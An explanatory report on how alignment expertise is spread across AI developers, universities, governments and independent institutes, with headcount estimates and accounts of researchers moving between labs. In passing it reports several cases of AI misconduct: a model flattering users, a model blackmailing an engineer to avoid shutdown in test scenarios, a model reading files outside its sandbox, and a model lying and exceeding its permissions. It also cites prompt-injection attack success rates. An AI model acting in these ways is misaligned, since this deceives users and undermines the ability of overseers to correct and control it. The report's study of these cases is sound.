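# Concentration of alignment expertise in a few AI developers

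## What alignment expertise is and why it matters who has it

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend and stay within the limits they set. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as making systems "behave as intended", but adds that they should be "responsive to human oversight". Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now hold conversations, write software and operate a computer for a user.

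An alignment researcher is someone whose main job is to find, test or apply alignment methods. There are not many of them, and a good share work at a few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Others work at universities, in governments and at research or evaluation institutes independent of the developers, such as METR and Redwood Research.

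Where alignment experts work matters because every developer has to align its own models. The skill of the staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helps users of another company's chatbot only if that skill, or something it produced, reaches that company. One developer's mistake can also affect many people. When OpenAI released a faulty update to ChatGPT in April 2025, the product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

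### What alignment staff do

A developer first trains a language model on its main body of text. The model can then continue almost any document, but it has no settled way of dealing with people. Later training, called post-training, shapes how it behaves. Alignment staff work before, during and after post-training.

AI developers begin by writing down what the model should do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company drafts its Model Spec, a public document that, among other things, ranks the instructions of OpenAI, outside software developers and users for cases where they conflict. Dozens of employees have contributed text. Anthropic has a counterpart that it calls a constitution, which anyone may reuse without asking permission. A company with no alignment staff could therefore have a respectable statement of intended behaviour within a day. Getting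 a model to follow the statement is harder, and OpenAI calls it "both an art and an active area of research".

Next, staff use the document to create reward signals, which are scores for how good an answer is, and example conversations for the model to imitate. Anthropic has Claude write examples from the constitution and rank possible answers. Small choices here can have large effects. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem and the model gives a considered answer. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. A model trained on the finished set misbehaved in about 1% of tests designed to tempt it. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. When they instead left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate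 was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the original result. A newcomer would have had trouble guessing in advance which of the two steps mattered.

The next step is post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The developer trains the model on good answers, has it respond to prompts, rates the responses using the reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Once the data and rewards exist, this part of the job comes closest to following a set procedure.

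Testing is partly routine too. To check compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI has one model grade another against a short written rubric. In one test, the model is instructed to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three. The rubric passes a single haiku and fails anything else. Looking for deception in a new frontier model takes far more work. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists expert reading of hundreds of transcripts, tens of thousands of generated test transcripts, and "many person-days of expert time". Even so, it was an outside partner that caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it.

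Alignment expertise includes the ability to trace a model's faults to their causes. From GPT‑5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and its reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality. By the time staff found the cause, the next model, GPT‑5.5, was already in training, with goblins in its data. This habit was harmless, but Anthropic used a similar investigation to trace a model's guessing of login credentials to training exercises that had accidentally rewarded guessing.

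Finally, alignment staff advise on release. In February 2026, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on the model, the review missed the most worrying behaviours, which appeared only in later, monitored use. The staff who advise do not necessarily make the final decision. At Anthropic, experts write up their findings, and a Responsible Scaling Officer determines how a model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. The company concedes that its conclusion on Mythos Preview "involves judgment calls", because the model had become too capable for many of the objectively scored tests.

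### A model that flattered its users

The faulty ChatGPT update of 2025 shows how these steps fit together, and OpenAI published an unusually full account of it. On 25 April the company finished rolling out a new version of its model GPT‑4o. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

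The Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of intended behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy. The problem seems to have started with the rewards instead. Among several other changes, the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a better one. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Post-training then made high-scoring answers more common, as it always does.

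The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

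Scoring the answers, updating the model and running the tests all followed set procedures. People had to use judgement to decide how much weight to give a new signal, what to test for, and whether to hold a launch because a few experienced people were uneasy. What requires judgement can change, though. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, so routine testing may let a later team catch a problem that this team could have caught only through judgement.

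Researchers still disagree about the cause of sycophancy in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of its effect that fits OpenAI's explanation. If, before RLHF, flattery is more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among its answers overall, training harder on the reward produces more flattery. The paper traces this imbalance to the preference data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews other work with similar findings, including a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy.

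*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from three open models, tested at every major checkpoint in their training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI was explaining a jump between two versions of one model, whereas the checkpoint study concerns where most of the sycophancy comes from. Dropping the thumbs-up signal might therefore undo the jump but leave most of the sycophancy in place.

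### Lagging in alignment and lagging in capability

Some alignment methods work well for developers who apply them well. In one set of fictional test scenarios, an AI model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so.

Part of that record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The later models were not trained on scenarios like the test, so their clean results are stronger evidence.

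The same research illustrates what "applying a method well" involves. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: that safety training had accidentally encouraged it, that it was a side effect of other training, or that safety training had left a gap. They settled mainly on the gap, because almost all of the safety training was chat, with no practice in using tools. The obvious remedy, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A developer who knew only to train on good behaviour would have missed this larger reduction.

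Not every developer gets good results. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, ran a benchmark on models from several developers. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against the most robust model from any other company. For most of the rest, the figure was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reported these figures and has an interest in them. Claude also ran with its standard blocking filters on, and the other models may not have had equivalents, though a gap this large is hard to explain by filters alone. Resistance to hidden instructions is also only one part of alignment.

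A lagging developer is one that is behind the leaders in alignment practice, whether or not it is behind in capability. Even within one company, a more capable model can be less aligned. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model at the time, but also as slightly less aligned than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on its automated audit. OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model promised a major improvement on its predecessor, especially in working without human help, but did poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). A company can therefore reach the frontier in capability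 without its alignment keeping up, and a company with a modest model can still align it carefully.

### Four things a lagging developer might lack

The most obvious candidate for alignment expertise is staff who can get right the kinds of judgement that went wrong with GPT‑4o. Some of their skill may be tacit, meaning that it is hard to convey in writing.

A developer might instead lack methods. Its staff may be capable but not know about, or not have adopted, a technique such as training on explained reasons.

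Computing power is the third candidate, since experiments, training runs and tests all require it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. The company treats monitoring as a safeguard separate from alignment, so the figure gives only a hint of how much computing power alignment work needs.

Lastly, a developer might lack leaders who want alignment work done. Leaders decide who gets computing power and whether a launch can wait. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence of alignment. Other leaders with the same staff and computing power could have gone ahead with both.

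A binding constraint is the input that would most improve the result if it alone were increased. One simple way to find it is to imagine giving a lagging developer only one of the four inputs, ask whether its next model would be better aligned, and then repeat the test separately for each of the others.

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is a useful example, although OpenAI was hardly a lagging developer at the time. More computing power would probably have changed nothing. A ready-made method of testing for sycophancy might well have stopped the update, and so might leaders who were more willing to act on the testers' unease, even with the same evidence. It is harder to say whether more people would have helped, because OpenAI's existing testers had sensed a problem and the company launched the update anyway.

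The opposite can happen as well, because inputs can complement one another. A skilled researcher without machines cannot run experiments, and machines without a skilled researcher may run the wrong ones. Suppose that one could score people, methods, computing power and leadership from 0 to 1, and that alignment were only as good as the weakest of them:

A = min(p, m, c, l)

A developer with 0.3 for people and 0.8 for everything else has an alignment score of 0.3. More people would raise the score, up to 0.8, and more of anything else would not, so people are the binding constraint. If computing power is also 0.3, adding only people or only computing power leaves the score at 0.3. The result of the thought test is then "no" all four times, although adding both would raise the score to 0.8.

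If the inputs multiply instead, so that A = p × m × c × l, increasing any of them helps a little, and the same increase helps most for the input that is lowest. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 in people raises the score by a third, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 in methods raises it by an eighth. These numbers are invented, and real developers may fit neither formula. But even if all four answers are negative, something could still help, and if all four are positive, there is no single bottleneck.

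The inputs are also hard to separate in practice. A researcher who changes jobs takes methods along. Leaders who care about alignment can buy the other three inputs, so the thought experiment lets them use only what the developer already has. They can move staff and machines onto alignment, or delay a launch. Over several years they would also hire and build, so a developer can be short of skilled people today because its leaders had other priorities two years ago.

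## How many people work on alignment and where they work

No official body keeps a register of alignment researchers. Public estimates run from a few hundred people to several thousand, mostly because the estimators disagree about whom to count. Some add up the staff of safety organisations, some look for safety jobs inside companies, and some count people who have written papers. Nearly all the estimates cover "AI safety", which is broader than alignment because it usually includes work to stop people from misusing AI and sometimes includes policy.

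### Adding up the organisations

The most detailed public count is largely one person's work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed every organisation he could find that does technical AI safety research, guessed how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each had, and added these up. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two researchers who each spend half their week on safety count as one. His first total was 620 FTEs at 68 active organisations in September 2025, which he later corrected to 604 at 67. A separate list of organisations working on governance, policy and advocacy came to about 500. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 people in technical work and 100 in non-technical work.

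McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and staff publications, then made an intuitive estimate of its size. Team pages are little help with the big companies, so for Google DeepMind, for example, he estimated how many people its safety research agenda and papers would require. He included only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so he didn't count an engineer who spends a day a week on alignment. Some of the estimates were very rough. For example, the first version listed a group called Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

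About 90 of the 620 people (15%) work at four AI developers: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. About 130 (21%) work in university groups. Another 50 or so (8%) work for government bodies, nearly all of them at the UK's AI Security Institute. More than half, about 350 people, work at independent institutes, small companies and training programmes. This group includes staff at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own (31 people), Goodfire, an interpretability company (29), and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception (19).

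Some people in that last group do not do research. Nearly 50 belong to MATS, Constellation and a London programme, which train researchers or give them somewhere to work. Others forecast AI progress or work on AI security. If the individual guesses are right, there are therefore fewer than 620 alignment researchers in the strict sense, though several readers thought the guesses were wrong.

### How fast the field is growing

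McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that the number of technical FTEs grew by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. The number of organisations grew by 24%. To get figures for past years, he assumed that every organisation had been the same size since it opened. In symbols, the estimate for year *t* is

N(t) = Σ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the 2025 size of organisation *i*, and the sum covers every organisation that existed in year *t*. Google DeepMind opened in 2010 and has 30 FTEs in the list, so it adds 30 people to every year from 2010 onwards. If it doubled its safety staff tomorrow, the method would double them in 2010 as well.

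This overstates how many people worked in the field in the early years. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, while the model gave about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Inflated early totals also make growth look slower than it was. Comparing the two surveys directly, from 300 people in 2022 to 604 in 2025, gives (604/300)^(1/3) − 1, or about 26% a year. That rate overstates growth, because McAleese searched more thoroughly the second time and found organisations he had missed in 2022. Real growth could well lie between the two rates.

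Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the 21% growth rate held for another year, there would be about 731 technical FTEs (604 × 1.21). At 26% there would be about 760, so the choice of rate makes little difference over one year. Such projections can easily be wrong. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about a fifth below what he then found. Another reader thought the newer curve was starting to flatten, and McAleese replied that the year was not over and that the data did not include all of its new organisations.

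### How many people the list leaves out

A larger uncertainty is how many people McAleese missed. In his 2022 survey, he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 survey raised that figure to more than 100. One reader argued that if every update adds people who had been in the field for years, the current list is probably missing people too, and the true total may be 50–100% higher. That would raise the 2026 projection to roughly 1,100 to 1,460 people.

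A change in McAleese's method weakens the reader's argument. In 2022 he assumed that organisations start small and grow steadily, but in 2025 he assumed that they had always been at full size. This raises the figure for 2016 even if he found nobody new. The upward revision is therefore partly a result of the method, and it is a poor guide to how many people are missing from the count today.

Checks by people who know a particular organisation are better evidence. Ben Plaut, an academic safety researcher, estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where he worked, had 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the list, and a third was surprised at how low the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were. If every organisation's true figure were a third to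 four-fifths higher than listed, as the first two readers' estimates suggest for theirs, the 2026 total would be about 970 to 1,320. But two cases are a small sample, and people are more likely to write in when a number is too low. At least one correction was downward. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had 25 people in the governance list, guessed that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

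Plaut also objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while many people do the same work elsewhere, especially in universities. For example, the count would miss a professor who thinks of herself as a language model researcher but spends half her time on new alignment methods. Plaut expected this omission to outweigh any overcounting. McAleese accepted the point. He had already written in an earlier thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that he suspected academic safety work was growing faster than the organisations he tracked.

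Estimates from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, have risen in a similar way. In 2023 *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* put the number working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe at about 400, with a likely range of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and perhaps another 800 people supported them in other roles. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, has since said he is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands, but not the tens of thousands. He bases this on knowing the organisations in the field. The newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned are unpublished. Sulzhenko, in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, quotes a similar figure of "a few thousand people" for the main risks from highly capable AI, and compares it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employed by a single environmental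 charity, the Nature Conservancy.

### Safety staff inside the leading companies

Counting jobs inside the companies gives much higher numbers than McAleese's. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she calls a "rough estimate" of how many people at the leading AI companies have safety as their job (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those numbers belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

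McAleese's list has 85 people at the same companies, with no entry for xAI. Most of the gap comes from OpenAI, which has 15 people in his list and about 200 in the newer figures. Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have 70 in his list and about 170 in the newer figures. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in the six months between the two counts, so a difference in definition is more plausible. Mentat points out that the column leaves "safety" undefined, and that the word can cover alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, policy, and "trust and safety", which deals with customers who misuse a product. A company with hundreds of millions of users may need many trust and safety staff, few of whom would know how to train a model to behave better.

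It is therefore a mistake to put the 373 into McAleese's total. Doing so would raise the number of FTEs from 620 to about 908 and the developers' share from 15% to 42%. Much of that increase would come from using a loose definition for the companies and a strict one for everybody else. Applying the loose definition to universities and independent institutes too would lower the developers' share, but nobody has made that count.

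The 3.4% can also mislead because it falls when a company hires salespeople, even if the safety team is growing, and the companies have been hiring a lot of salespeople. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the companies' advertised vacancies by type of role for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). Over a year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research of every kind made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

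Denain and Hutcheson do not separate safety research from other research, but their figures can be used to estimate the maximum number of openings for alignment researchers at OpenAI. They found 21 openings there for work on computer chips and put these at 3% of the total, which implies about 700 openings and therefore about 50 in research. Openings for alignment researchers must be fewer than that. The number of hires could still be higher, because they warn that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none.

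Their data also include a group that the safety headcounts probably leave out. xAI was advertising 27 "human data" jobs, while other companies mostly buy this work from outside firms. People in these jobs label examples and rate answers, and post-training depends on such ratings. Whether they count as alignment staff is a matter of definition, since they help apply an alignment method but someone else decides what they should reward.

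Headcounts at these companies can also go out of date quickly. According to a former researcher interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024.

### Counting papers and authors

Publications are easier to count than jobs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers searched for words related to safety and had a language model check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 of them academic and 383 corporate.

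Papers in this field can have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also split the credit for each paper among them. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper. By this count, the universities produced 438 papers and the companies 255, or 37% of the total.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. The real gap is probably wider, because the dataset leaves out citations to OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper had 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's papers in the dataset combined. However, citations measure influence, and companies with widely used products receive some of their citations because of those products.

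The companies' influence also comes mainly from work on alignment and pre-release testing, while the universities give far more attention to ethics and bias. Because the study's "safety and reliability" category includes privacy, policy and bias as well as alignment, the companies' share of alignment papers alone may be higher than 37%. But the study covers only six American universities, a small part of academia, and adding the rest would lower that share.

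Neither share can be used to estimate a share of people, because companies publish so little, and researchers whose work goes straight into the next model without being published don't appear in the data. When credit for joint papers is divided, Anthropic produced 62 papers on any aspect of generative AI in just over five years and OpenAI produced 64, compared with 878 from Carnegie Mellon University. Google DeepMind published far more than either company, but its output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

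The same problem affects attempts to measure how much of each company's research is about safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers based on their titles. The safety share had clearly fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI, the opposite of what their reputations would suggest. But Finke had missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and accepted that the analysis needed redoing. A commenter added that the companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, which means outsiders can't tell what fraction of their total research is about safety.

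Counting authors comes closer to counting people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with all 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 6,442 on safety or ethics. It found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, about sixteen times McAleese's total.

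Most of those 9,634 people are not alignment researchers in any useful sense, since 87% of them published only one paper in nearly six years. Many were presumably students or occasional collaborators. The 1,233 with two or more papers are a better guide to how many people have stayed with the subject. That figure excludes another 2,328 repeat authors whose papers touched on both safety and ethics, though a single ethics keyword among the safety ones is enough to put someone in that group. Adding them gives about 3,560. The count also misses some people, because Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, and a company researcher who publishes only on a blog would not appear. Even so, a range of 1,200 to 3,600 people over six years fits reasonably well with Todd's "thousands", if one counts people who spend only part of their time on safety.

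### Governments, Meta and China

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the largest government employer in the field. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. That may be a little low, since the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. McAleese had estimated 50 technical staff and 25 in governance. By the institute's count, its technical staff alone would outnumber his estimates for the safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

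Their work differs from the developers', however. One team attacks the safeguards on new models. It took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT, and it reports such findings to the company so that the company can fix them. This is alignment work in that it tests whether a model stays within its limits, but it gives the testers less practice in the other half of the job, changing the model's training so that it does.

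The best available figures for the other public bodies are McAleese's guesses, which are now more than a year old. He guessed that the European AI Office had 50 people and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had 10. He listed both under governance, so the technical total excludes them, although some of their staff may well test models.

Meta has 5 people in the 2025 list, in a new team for "superintelligence alignment and safety". This is probably too low, because McAleese's figures for other companies are far below later ones, but no better number has replaced it.

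The largest gap in these counts is Chinese developers. McAleese's technical list includes no Chinese companies, and its only Chinese entry is a group of 10 at Peking University. His governance list adds four Chinese organisations with 35 people between them. Plaut named the missing Chinese groups as one of the list's main faults. The company headcounts and paper counts do not fill the gap, because Olson looked at four Western companies and Strauss and colleagues looked at American institutions. Finke left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu because they have no convenient index of their research. People at these companies do post-training and decide what to reward, but the lists do not show how many, which makes any worldwide figure for concentration doubtful.

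### How much of the field works at the developers

A much higher figure for concentration comes from an online argument among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has strongly influenced AI safety. One participant estimated that about 55% of the movement's "talent-weighted" safety people work at Anthropic. "Talent-weighted" means that researchers count for more if the participant thinks highly of them. The estimate rests on private spreadsheets, and nobody else can check the weights. It also excludes everyone outside the movement, including most academics and probably many of the staff at other companies.

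The 55% figure cannot describe the field as a whole. If McAleese is right about the number of people outside Anthropic, the company would need about 690 safety staff to make up 55% of the total, but Olson found only 373 at four companies combined. The figure could still be roughly right as a guess about where one community's most admired researchers have gone, which would matter to an employer trying to hire from that community.

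None of these counts measures how many people have aligned a frontier model themselves, which is what a lagging developer would most want to know. Nearly all of these people must be current or former employees of the frontier developers, since nobody else trains such models. If expertise means having done this, it is about as concentrated as it could be, even if most people who study alignment work elsewhere. The shares below depend just as heavily on who is counted.

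| Everyone or everything in the count | Part of it | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety FTEs, 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 15% | McAleese |
| Technical AI safety FTEs, 2025 | Anthropic | 6% | McAleese |
| Safety staff at four companies, 2026 | OpenAI | about 54% | Mentat |
| All employees of the same four companies, 2026 | Safety staff | 3.4% | Mentat |
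| Safety and reliability papers, credit divided among authors, 2020–25 | Five companies (the rest are from six universities) | 37% | Strauss and colleagues |
| Safety and reliability papers, credit not divided, 2020–25 | Five companies (the rest are from six universities) | 33% | Strauss and colleagues |
| Job openings at Anthropic, March 2026 | Research of every kind | 12% | Denain and Hutcheson |
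| Job openings at OpenAI, March 2026 | Research of every kind | 7% | Denain and Hutcheson |
| "Talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism | Anthropic | about 55% | Private tally |

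## How researchers move between companies, universities, governments and independent institutes

Headcounts show where alignment researchers work at one moment, but many of them change jobs. A team that leaves one developer may join a rival. Most of the well-documented moves are from OpenAI, and more of them are to Anthropic than to any other employer.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Fortune (2024) reports that they were concerned OpenAI was putting commerce ahead of safety. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes a worry that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disputed the first account in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. He pointed out that he had helped to commercialise OpenAI's GPT-3, and said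 the disagreement was about how to commercialise the technology. In all three accounts, the founders did not trust OpenAI to handle the technology as they would have. They also left as a group, so they could keep working with familiar colleagues.

A second wave of moves followed in 2024. OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to align systems more intelligent than people, and had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's complaint in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had joined Anthropic by the end of the month. 苗 (2026) reports in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, a Chinese article on the companies' safety teams, that Leike built a team there called Alignment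 Science to work on much the same problems, such as how people can supervise a model more capable than they are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, was the former researcher who said that nearly half of its long-term safety staff had left. He told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 remained. This is one person's count, but it is plausible because Goldman names ten people besides Kokotajlo among the roughly 14 who left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

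Kokotajlo attributed the departures to people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also described a chilling effect on anyone trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said he could not speak for everyone who had left, and at least one of them gave a different account. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines.

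Some researchers stay at a company after it disbands their team. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could do similar work. A developer that disbands a team may therefore lose less expertise than headlines suggest, although the team's members may lose influence over priorities.

Researchers continued to move to Anthropic in 2026. Andrea Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team on how models should behave and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5. 苗 reports that in January 2026 she joined Leike's team to work on how Claude behaves in unfamiliar situations. Leike was a former colleague, which may well have been part of the attraction. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two important hires can attract others, and that a major departure can lead to more.

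Some people have moved in the other direction. In February 2026 OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness, a job that deals with severe risks from its models.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI closed two more teams after Superalignment. In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned as leader of AGI Readiness, a team that worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). The team ended when he left. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he was leaving too and called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Both went on to non-profit work on AI safety.

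The other was Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created in September 2024 and disbanded in February 2026. The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, but it had the broader and vaguer job of keeping the development of AGI true to the company's mission of benefiting humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, and became chief futurist. The other six members moved to research and product teams within OpenAI, so none of the seven left the company, at least at first.

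Achiam resigned in July 2026 after nine years at the company. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and also left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, whose exit became public in August. By 苗's count, Heidecke was the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years.

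OpenAI presented the July changes as a reorganisation. It put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment, so that safety staff would have an earlier say in decisions about models and releases. Mark Chen, the head of research, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo suggested that the company might have wanted fewer safety procedures in the way of its products, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence. An unnamed source told Axios that the wider run of executive departures that summer was an overdue removal of weak leaders.

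These explanations come from the company's side and do not establish why each person left. A company can also lose a leader without losing the team. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that Heidecke's interim replacement would be Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI. In September, with Jain in charge of safety systems, the company shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra because of its alignment results. OpenAI could still find serious faults in a model and act on them after the departures.

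### Google DeepMind and the data on moves

Anthropic has also recruited staff from Google DeepMind. Arthur Conmy, known for tracing how language models carry out particular tasks internally, moved to Anthropic in June 2026 and said the aim was to align models during training. That is a reason to choose a developer over a university or an institute, since outsiders usually get access to a frontier model only after it has been trained.

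John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, made the same move that month. He is not an alignment researcher, but his case shows how attractive Anthropic had become to researchers in general. According to Axios, top researchers weigh money, computing power, a company's chance of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that position responsibly. Anthropic and OpenAI had a financial advantage in 2026 because both were expected to go public, so their staff could hope for a larger gain than employees of a company already on the stock market.

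Two firms have tried to measure such moves. SignalFire, an investment company, tracks more than 650 million workers in a database (SignalFire, 2025). It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Nolan). Zeki Data found that, of the research and advanced engineering staff who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

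| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
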